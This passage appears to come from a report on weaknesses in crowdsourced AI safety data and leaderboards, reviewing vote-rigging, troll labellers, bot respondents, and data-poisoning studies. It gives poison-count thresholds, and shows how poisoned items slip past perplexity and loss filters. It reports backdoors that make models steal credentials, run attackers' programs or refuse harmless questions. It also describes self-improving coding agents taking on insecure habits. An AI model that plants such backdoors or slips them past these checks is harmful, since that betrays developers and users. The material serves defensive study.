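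A safety test that accepts attack prompts from the public has the same weakness. Supporters of one model could submit hundreds of working attacks of a type that model resists, and every one would pass a validity check. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. That would work against obvious clusters, such as prompts in one language, but somebody must define the groups, and an attacker can choose a less obvious one. To counter the addition of extra models, they tried giving more weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

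The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Gaining two or three places took under 2% of the votes, or about 2,000 in this dataset. On Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000. Small projects can't rely on a large number of votes for protection, but they may be able to choose better voters. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that a set of 3,355 judgements by 58 expert-level annotators, mostly graduate students, was substantially more robust than crowdsourced votes.

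### Has anyone rigged the live site?

There is no public proof that anyone has rigged Arena with false votes. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts, but that was in early 2025, and a careful attack would look like ordinary voting. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test their attacks on the live rankings. Their simulations therefore show how far a given number of false votes would move a ranking if Arena accepted them, but not how many it would accept.

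The motive has become stronger because people can now bet on the rankings. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target?* describes a Polymarket bet on which company will lead Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year?* lists $77,500 of trading on the score a new Claude model would have when it entered the leaderboard. Castle sells bot detection, so it has an interest in the threat, but its example from music is worrying. In June 2026 a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart, and a betting market paid out on the result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams, which moved the song down to fourth place. Nobody has proved that gamblers were responsible. Still, a false result may only need to last until a deadline, and the same would be true if a company used a safety ranking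 to decide whether to release a model.

The documented gaming of Arena was done by a developer, without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many results raises the score by luck alone. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high. Meta also entered a version customised to appeal to voters. In a response quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena would change its rules.

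The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions of a model. But if they release one, its score remains "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes, which should remove the part of the gain that came from luck. Arena also now shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, so readers can see when a rise of two places means little.

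Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes for outsiders to audit, but some of the votes may not be enough to find a problem. In *SlopBench*, the arena's 1,587 accepted votes should mean 3,174 appearances by models, two per vote, but the counts for individual models add up to 2,914. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a cap on each visitor's votes, but nobody can confirm it without the full voting record.

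Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models with reward models based on millions of user votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. A false vote could therefore now affect the score of a model the voter never saw.

### Trolls who label safety data

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when trolls supply some of the labels that teach a model what counts as safe. For their benchmark, SafetyMix, they took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled and divided them among invented users, with about ten messages each. Half of the users are helpers, who label everything correctly, and half are trolls, all of one type. They trained a small language model to recognise unsafe messages from 200 of these examples, then measured its errors on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving safe and unsafe messages equal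 weight overall.

They also tested several ways of filtering the training data. The basic method trains the model on part of the data and has it label the rest. If its label differs from the user's, the filter removes that message. A user-level filter instead counts how often this happens to each user, and removes everything from anyone who exceeds a limit. The error rates were:

| Type of troll | No filter | Remove messages | Remove users | Remove both | Remove all troll data |
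|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Does the same with hard-to-judge messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Often labels at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Sends only subtly unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

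The last column is an ideal that organisers can't reach, because it requires knowing who the trolls are. Ju and colleagues conclude that user-level methods work best, but removing whole users was never better than removing messages. The clear gains came from doing both. Most trolls give some correct labels, which are worth keeping when data is scarce, and a combined filter can limit expulsion to the worst users. With no trolls, the combined filter raised the error rate slightly, from 4% to 5%.

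A user's whole record helps because several disagreements with the model are stronger evidence of trolling than one. Suppose the model labels 80% of messages correctly, so it disagrees with a helper 20% of the time. If a troll reverses 80% of labels, the model disagrees with that troll 68% of the time. Removing every disputed message would discard a fifth of the helpers' work. If the organisers instead look at ten messages from each person and expel anyone with five or more disagreements, they catch 94% of the trolls and lose 3% of the helpers, assuming the model's mistakes are independent. OpenAssistant's moderators used the same principle by hand when they ranked users on the Trollboard.

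The exception is the troll who sends only subtly unsafe messages and marks them safe, which Ju and colleagues call a "gaslight troll". Against these trolls, every filter in the table made the model worse than using no filter. The researchers think part of the reason is that the training data contains no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model learns the trolls' standard and judges honest users by it. Something else must also contribute, because the user-level filter removed 63% of these trolls' messages and none from helpers, yet the error rate still rose to 38%. This is the most worrying troll for a safety project, because a competent saboteur would probably behave the same way.

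Ju and colleagues also tried their methods on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Crowdworkers had judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Three crowdworkers judged each of the 527 messages in the test, which came from 81 conversations. An existing safety classifier identified bad messages more accurately when each message's score also reflected the same person's other messages. The test is closer to real use than the invented trolls, but it only shows that people who send one rude or careless message tend to send others. The users hadn't labelled anything, so the test doesn't measure how well the method detects deliberately false labels. Using a person's record also doesn't help against someone who opens a new account for every few labels.

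### When a machine passes the attention check

Organisers often use attention checks, questions that anyone who reads properly should get right, to exclude bots and careless people. The public arena in *RSI Arena* (2026) included some comparisons with one off-topic answer. Voters passed 100 of 102 of these checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. Few of these voters can have been clicking at random, but a language model would also pass these checks.

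For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in surveys. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks and also got past logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are meant to expose machines. An attention check can therefore slightly increase the share of bots among contributors. For example, if a project has 800 careful people who pass 98% of the time, 150 careless people who pass 30% of the time, and 50 bots that pass 99.8% of the time, one check raises the bots' share from 5% to 5.7%.

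Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and two later papers overstate the danger and conflate distinct risks. One member of the team works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. They have a point, since an experiment with one capable agent can't show how many real respondents are bots. For a safety project, though, what such an agent can do matters more than how many bots there are now, because a motivated attacker can use one.

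Sincere people use AI too. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of their survey participants said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions, and that machine-written answers were more alike than human ones. Such participants may be real, separate people who mean well, so identity checks and account limits wouldn't affect them.

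When volunteers copy answers from the same chatbot, their votes are no longer independent. If two of five volunteers do this, and everyone including the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 94% to 90%, the same as with three independent volunteers. If three copy it, the chatbot's answer always wins and the majority is right only 80% of the time. If 34% of labellers copied the same chatbot and five were chosen at random for each item, its answer would determine the majority on 22% of items. This is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues' 34% figure is for written answers, and people may need less help with a simple label.

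The Dawid-Skene model would wrongly count this agreement as evidence of reliability, as it would with any shared misreading. If the chatbot is one of the models the project wants to test, its own mistakes would be scored as correct.

Organisers can look for this by having several popular models label the same items. A contributor who repeatedly makes the same unusual mistakes on gold items as one particular model is probably copying it. Agreement with a model on easy items is not evidence of copying, because everybody agrees on those.

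## Controlled experiments with poisoned training data and benchmarks

Unlike rigged votes, which distort a ranking, poisoned training data changes the model itself. To find out how much poisoned data this takes, researchers add some to a dataset, train a model on it and compare the model's behaviour with and without the trigger. These experiments measure what poisoned data does once it is in a dataset, but not how often anyone tries to put it there. Most use models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

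### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that planting a simple backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, even as models and their training sets grow. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

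The team trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, but some of the smaller models got half or twice as much. The team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The study measured this by perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

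A second backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The team varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. More were needed when many fell into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps for the attack to work.

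Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the position of a volunteer project, whose dataset has thousands of items and not billions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They fitted this equation to the results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples:

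$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

According to an equation that Souly and colleagues found by computer search, an attacker would need about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach 80% success, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other equations would fit about as well. For the language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, success passed 80% between 50 and 90 examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. The threshold also depends on the training settings, and in the smallest of those datasets it rose from 20 to 90 examples as they made each training step smaller.

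The Llama tests don't show whether thousands of honest refusals would have made the backdoor harder to plant, which matters for safety data. This is because the number of honest refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, and all the extra clean data consisted of harmless conversations.

### Why a count matters more than a share

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each poisoned document strengthens the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour by $u$, and each clean document removes a small fraction $d$ of whatever strength $a$ has built up. If a share $f$ of the documents is poisoned, the strength changes per document by roughly

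$$fu - da$$

Early in training, the strength $a$ is small, so there is little to forget, and after $n$ documents $a$ is about $fnu$. Since $fn$ is the number of poisoned documents, the strength at this stage depends on that number rather than on their share of the data. If training lasts long enough for forgetting to offset the gains from new poisoned documents, the strength settles at $fu/d$, which depends on the share.

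The experiments look like the early case, presumably because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so some forgetting does occur. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the additional clean text in their training data.

A fixed number of poisoned examples becomes harder to find by reading a sample as the dataset grows. Fifty poisoned examples are 5% of a dataset of 1,000, so a reviewer who reads a few dozen items will probably find one. In a dataset of 100,000, the same fifty are only one item in 2,000.

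The poisoned share still matters for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a model's general quality on clean text declines as that share rises. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned models on poisoned text written by another model and found that mixing in clean data could weaken the attack.

### More complicated behaviour takes more poison

Making a model produce gibberish is about the simplest goal an attacker could have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Two studies from September and October 2026 tested attacks of that more serious kind.

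Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned an agent to do what the user asked while also sending the user's login credentials to an attacker. Across 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, but reaching it became common from about 1,000.

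The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, but the threshold was roughly ten times as high as for switching languages. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance, and in one group of four runs that differed only in their random seed, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these tests, so they are weaker evidence about large datasets than the tests by Souly and colleagues, which covered a hundredfold range.

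The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining text, the huge body of text that a model learns from first. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run the attacker's program. In one set of tests, the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might naturally contain. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of requests in the largest model (4 billion parameters), 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1%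 in the smallest. With a rare string as the trigger, it worked on 10.5% of requests in the largest model.

In these figures, a request counts as a success if the backdoor fired at least once in 32 tries. A backdoor that fires on 8% of single tries would score $1 - 0.92^{32}$, or 93%, on this measure. The 92.7% figure is therefore not the chance that the agent misbehaves on any one occasion, though an attacker who can wait for many users does get many tries.

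Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, running each once and using only the rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests. With 50,000 it worked on 0.8%, so chance has a large effect at these doses. The low doses might have worked better with the ordinary text as the trigger.

| Backdoored behaviour | Where the poison went | Poisoned examples | Result |
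|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Pretraining, up to 13 billion parameters | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Switching language | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50–90 | Passed 80% success |
| Stealing credentials | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | About 1,000 | Often at least 90% success |
| Running the attacker's program | Pretraining, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 1.4% of requests, in 32 tries |

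The studies support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but they don't support 250 as a general safety threshold. Fewer are enough to implant a simple behaviour during fine-tuning, and implanting a complicated one during pretraining probably takes far more.

### Poisoned preferences

Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned preference data could plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, even though a contributor who only chooses between two answers has less control than one who writes them. PoisonBench, a 2025 set of tests for attacks on preference data, found that these attacks also work with direct preference optimisation, which uses no reward model. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind didn't vary the mix of clean and poisoned data, so they can't separate the effect of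 the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data.

Developers normally fine-tune a model on example answers first and on preferences afterwards, often with data from different sources. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned one or both of these stages in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The example answers included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time before preference training. This number of poisoned examples agrees well with the counts from the fine-tuning experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

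Clean preference training then brought success down to almost zero. When the preference data was poisoned too, the outcome depended on the training method:

| What the attacker poisoned | Method of preference training | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% of refusals | Either | Near zero |
| 2% of preference pairs | Direct preference optimisation | 100% |
| 0.5% of refusals and 1% of pairs | Direct preference optimisation | Nearly 100% |
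| 5% of preference pairs | Reward model | No meaningful success |
| 2% of refusals and 5% of pairs | Reward model | High |

The figure for poisoning 2% of pairs alone comes from the smallest model. The combinations are more worrying because a team that tested the poisoned refusal dataset with only clean preference training after it would conclude that the dataset was harmless. Half a per cent of the refusals is fewer than 25 examples, and a volunteer project can't know which other datasets a developer will combine with its own.

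Clean preference training barely weakened the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which worked on 92.0% of requests before the training and 91.3% after. The result probably differed from Sanderson and colleagues' because of what the clean data covered. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data directly opposed the backdoor by teaching models to handle harmful requests safely, while Hu and colleagues' data taught safe conversation and contained nothing about the attacker's command. Souly and colleagues also reduced the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30% with about 100 examples that directly contradicted it. But a developer can write such examples only after working out what the backdoor does.

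### Changing a model's general habits

An attacker may instead want to change how a model behaves for everyone, without a trigger. This appears to take many more false preferences. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) started from an existing attack that makes a model's answers longer by reversing 5% of the preference labels. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, a more efficient way of choosing the labels cut the number reversed by 20–30%, to about 5,600–6,400.

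On that dataset, the attack needed fewer labels but had a weaker effect. The answers grew less than under the original attack, and in one model only half as much. The method reduced the number of labels needed by 8–13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, and not at all on one of 3,820. The attacker therefore needed roughly 3.5–4.6% of the labels where the method helped, and 5% where it didn't. That is far more than a handful of labels, though a few very active volunteers could supply them in a small project.

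Theory also points to a share. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues in which an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. For an attacker who can only reverse existing labels, they prove that the number of reversals $k$ must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

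Here $g$ is the total pull that the original data would exert on a model that already behaved as the attacker wants, and $\beta$ is a training setting. Reversing one label can offset at most $2\beta$ of that pull.

The formula suggests why this result and the 250-document result can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If the attacker wants longer answers in general, honest comparisons throughout the dataset counteract the attack, so $g$ grows with the size of the dataset and the attacker needs a fixed share of it. If the attacker wants a change only when a trigger appears, and no honest example contains that trigger, the honest data barely counteracts the attack and $g$ need not grow. The theorem covers a simplified class of models, so this explains the pattern but does not predict the numbers.

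An open project's honest majority therefore protects it fairly well against someone who wants to shift the model's overall standards, but poorly against someone who wants a narrow exception to them.

### Poisoned data that improves a benchmark score

Poisoned data can harm developers only if they choose to use it. Wu and colleagues studied how an attacker could give them a reason to do so. Training on the data in their BenchDoor attack raises a model's score on a public benchmark and also plants a backdoor.

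They tested it on three tasks: MMLU, the multiple-choice exam; a test of whether tweets are positive or negative; and FalseReject, which contains harmless questions that models often refuse because they sound dangerous. On FalseReject the backdoor made a model refuse harmless questions about chosen topics. They combined the three tasks with two models and five scenarios, which makes 30 configurations. All 30 improved the benchmark score:

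| What the developer trained on | Gain in score (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data, with an untouched test | 2–37 | 92–100% |
| The poisoned test itself | 19–53 | 87–100% |
| New examples that an AI model based on the poisoned test | 19–43 | 94–100% |
| The same, after removing those too similar to the test | 17–42 | 90–100% |
| Poisoned training data, with a test rigged to reward it | 15–47 | 82–100% |

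The first row is the fairest measure of the incentive, because the benchmark was sound and the developer didn't train on it. The gain on MMLU in that row was only 2 to 4 points. In the next three rows, much of the gain must come from training on the test questions or closely similar ones.

The poison made up 2–10% of the supplied data, and the clean remainder presumably produced most of the improvement. Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned models with models that had never trained on the supplied data, so the gains don't show whether a clean version of the data would have produced larger ones. Their success rates also include any inputs that the original model would have handled as the attacker wanted, such as harmless questions it already refused.

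Both models were small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and each configuration ran only once. Results in *SilentCall* varied widely between random seeds, so any single figure here may be unreliable, though luck is very unlikely to explain 30 successes out of 30. The experiments don't test whether a real developer would adopt the data.

The attack was much weaker when the poisoned data were preferences. Under direct preference optimisation, it succeeded at most 30% of the time, compared with 100% in the test where Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of pairs. Wu and colleagues found that their models had learned to favour the poisoned answers but often didn't write them.

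This is possible because the method rewards only the gap between two answers. Suppose the chosen answer starts with a probability of 1% and the rejected one with 10%, and training lowers them to 0.8% and 0.1%. The model favoured the rejected answer ten to one before training and favours the chosen answer eight to one afterwards, yet it writes the chosen answer less often. Sanderson and colleagues may have had an easier target, since a model that has learned to refuse can usually still comply, and the attack only has to stop it from refusing. The tasks differ too much to say which result is more typical.

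### Poisoned tests for agents that rewrite themselves

A poisoned test can do lasting damage even if nobody trains a model on it. Some experimental coding agents attempt programming tasks, examine their failures and then rewrite their own tools or instructions, while the underlying language model stays the same. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, gave three such agents five poisoned tasks that rewarded code for skipping a security check on websites. They then gave each agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each, for which secure code would have worked.

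| Agent | Language model | Insecure answers to ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs |
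| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs |

Agents that had improved themselves on a clean version of the five tasks gave no insecure answers. The contaminated agents also wrote insecure code in at least 10 of 15 attempts at a larger task in which connecting to a website was only a small part.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack because its instructions called for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, so it never built the kind of tool the attack relied on. Roesner and Kohno then changed those instructions, which a real attacker couldn't do, but the attack still failed with two of the three language models. One produced an unsafe tool but never used it, and Sonnet 4.5 refused to make the unsafe behaviour the default. The attack succeeded completely against Sonnet 4.5 in the other two agents, so a capable model isn't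 reliable protection by itself.

Of the five flaws the researchers tried first, only the skipped website check led to a dependable attack. An attempt to make agents write a hidden backdoor into programs was far less effective. Agents tended to treat the backdoor as a peculiarity of the task at hand. The researchers later partly succeeded with two more flaws. One, which lets forged data through, appeared in between 15 and 43 of 48 answers, depending on the agent.

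The Self-Improving Coding Agent's committee of three AI reviewers, which must consider every change, let the insecure instruction through. In one run, the agent had described the habit as bad for security and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction remained.

Roesner and Kohno then let one contaminated version of each agent continue improving on other tasks. With clean tasks, 28 to 30 of 30 answers were still insecure. With a general set of security tests, to which they had added one for this flaw, 27 to 30 were. Only tasks designed to penalise the flaw clearly reduced the number of insecure answers, to 8 of 30 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and to zero in the other two agents. Only Hyperagents deleted the insecure instruction altogether.

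These results come from one or two runs per combination, and Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, was no longer one by late 2026. Every task in the poisoned set was malicious, so Roesner and Kohno leave open whether five bad tasks among several hundred honest ones would have any effect, which is the situation an open project would face.

### When a test set becomes training data

Bad items can move a test score only so far, but that limit doesn't cap the harm if a developer trains on them, which organisers can't prevent after publishing the items. BenchDoor worked when a developer trained on the test directly, and almost as well when an AI model had rewritten the items and a filter had removed the closest copies. A developer might train on rewritten items in good faith, by using a well-regarded safety test as a source of ideas for new training examples.

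Two per cent of the African challenge's 4,216 attacks would be 84 items. That many training examples with a consistent trigger and reply could be enough to backdoor a fine-tuned model, but the same number of test items would change a score by at most two percentage points.

An attacker gains more by supplying answers as well as prompts. Developers will normally pair an attack prompt with a refusal, so someone who contributes only the prompt has little control over what a model later learns from it. A contributor who also writes the answer key, or decides whether a reply counts as safe, controls both halves of the training example. Projects that collect answers or labels for a test therefore need to check them as carefully as training data, even if they never intend to train a model.

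The test is unlikely to reveal the poisoning. A model trained on the poisoned items will usually score higher on them, and if the answer key contains the poisoned answers, backdoored behaviour will be scored as correct.

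## Tests of defences: filters, audits and limits on each contributor

A poisoned test is unlikely to expose a poisoned model, so organisers need to deal with bad items before anyone trains on them. They can try to find and remove those items, or limit the damage from any that get through.

### Filtering out unusual items

Automatic filters give every item a suspicion score and discard the items with the highest scores. A perplexity filter treats hard-to-predict text as suspicious. If a language model gives the $L$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$, the perplexity is

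$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t\right)$$

so a text whose tokens each had a one in 50 chance has a perplexity of 50. A meaningless trigger phrase pushes the figure up.

To apply a loss filter, the organisers train a model on the whole suspect dataset, then measure how badly it predicts each item's answer. A false answer should contradict the honest data and so stay hard to predict.

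Spectral-signature filtering also starts with a model trained on the suspect data, but uses the model's internal representation of each item, which is a long list of numbers. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the method for models that process computer code:

1. Take all the items with the same label and calculate their average representation.
2. Subtract that average from each item's representation.
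3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the direction in which the items differ most.
4. Score each item by how far it lies along that direction, and remove the highest scores.

If a backdoor strongly affects the representations, the poisoned items cluster at one end. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reported that the method often removed every poisoned image, and that retrained models then did almost as well on triggered images as models trained without the poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images that closely resembled clean ones. Each test had 100 poisoned images among 800, and the threshold was set to flag 135. The filter found none of the poisoned images in most of the tests and about half in one.

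### Poisoned items that look too ordinary

Wu and colleagues tested perplexity and loss filters on the data from their BenchDoor attack, which raises a model's benchmark score while planting a backdoor. They compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean items, and set the perplexity threshold so that the filter would discard at most 5% of the clean ones. The last two columns show how often a filter rates a random poisoned item as more suspicious than a random clean one; guessing would give 50%.

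| Task | Poisoned items caught by perplexity | Poisoned item rated more suspicious: perplexity | Poisoned item rated more suspicious: loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 2.8% | 41% | 3% |
| Mood of tweets | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Both filters did worse than guessing because the poisoned items looked more ordinary than the clean ones. The typical poisoned tweet had a perplexity of 59, against 233 for a clean tweet. Poisoned items also had lower loss, probably because a backdoor is a simple rule, with the same response whenever the trigger appears, and models learn simple rules quickly.

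Wu and colleagues remark that filtering in the opposite direction may help, and on these data it would have. Removing the items with the lowest loss would have separated poisoned from clean items almost perfectly, although low perplexity would still have been a weak signal on the exam questions, at 59%. But a defender doesn't know in advance which direction is right. A low-loss filter would probably also discard standard refusals, which are very predictable and an important part of safety training data. A high-perplexity filter would discard some honest items too. For example, an English-trained model would assign very high perplexity to an honest question in Yoruba.

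Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested other filters on an attack that makes a model repeat questions written by other contributors. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and ran three anomaly detectors on the prompts alone, the answers alone, and both together. They also asked a language model to judge each example. The best detector configuration caught 39% of the poisoned examples, but 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. Most of the other configurations caught nothing, and the language model caught 4%.

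A filter that caught 39 of 100 poisoned examples would leave 61. In the same study, 50 were enough to let an attacker recover 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.4%, so even the best filter might not have stopped the attack. However, the researchers scored each example separately. The poisoned prompts all followed one template, so a moderator who read everything from one account together might well have noticed the pattern.

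*Phantom Transfer* is the hardest case for filters. The researchers told a model to like a certain person, country or religion and to answer ordinary questions concisely, then deleted every answer that hinted at the preference. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. A language model given an exact description of how the attack worked and what it promoted flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned items. The same types of filter caught every example of a cruder attack that used an odd trigger word, so the low detection rate wasn't simply due to weak filters.

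None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. Spectral signatures made practically no difference, but the method needs clean items to compare with poisoned ones, and every item in the main datasets was poisoned. A volunteer project would more often have only a small minority of poisoned items.

### Rewriting contributions before training

Organisers can have a language model rewrite every contributed item, instead of deciding which ones are bad, in the hope that this removes triggers and harmful content. In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026), a program finds the examples in a trusted collection that are most similar to each item and shows them to the model as a guide to safe content.

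The tests covered five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting with trusted examples cut this to 30.7%, and rewriting without them cut it to 40.2%. The method also weakened poison that had no trigger. After training on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious, the four models complied with 57–76% of harmful requests without rewriting and 26–35% with it. This is a large improvement, but one model that had complied with 2% before the poisoning still complied with 33% after the defence.

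Rewriting the data increased total running time modestly, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes (38.5%), in the test that measured it. To check for side effects, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean general-purpose dataset, trained the four models on it and gave them seven standard tests. Average scores stayed the same for one model and rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points for the others.

Paraphrasing removes only some kinds of trigger. Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase their poisoned exam questions. Rare words never survived, and invisible characters survived in fewer than 1% of items. But a trigger based on the format of the answer options always survived, and one based on topic, which paraphrasing is supposed to preserve, survived in more than 99% of items. In *Phantom Transfer*, paraphrasing every answer reduced one preference in GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% of replies to 24%, but another rose from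 36% to 52%.

Rewriting also doesn't suit much of what safety projects collect. An attack prompt often works only because of its exact wording, so a rewritten version tests something else. A rewriter instructed to make everything safe would ruin a collection of harmful requests, and it would probably remove the dialects and local expressions that the project recruited volunteers to provide.

### Preference training that allows for false labels

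Preference data allows a different defence, because a dishonest voter can only reverse a choice between two existing answers. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) build on the fact that the possible harm from each reversal is known before training. They represent each answer as a list of numbers, and $v_i$ is the difference between the two lists for comparison $i$. In the simplified class of models they study, reversing the label changes that comparison's contribution to the training gradient by exactly $\beta v_i$, where $\beta$ is a training setting. The size of this change, $s_i = \beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, is the same whichever answer the voter chose.

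Organisers who expect at most $K$ false labels can therefore remove the $K$ comparisons with the largest $s_i$, without identifying the false ones. They can instead keep these comparisons but give them less weight.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels reversed, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting model's choices departed from those of a model trained on clean data, where zero means no difference. When the attacker reversed the comparisons with the largest $s_i$, removing the top 30% reduced the departure from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. This attack is close to the best case for the defence, because the attacker reversed the same comparisons that the method discards.

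The improvement was much smaller against an attacker who chose labels to push the model towards a particular target. With a penalty that kept the model near its starting point, the departure was 0.1296, and removing comparisons as well lowered it only to 0.1176.

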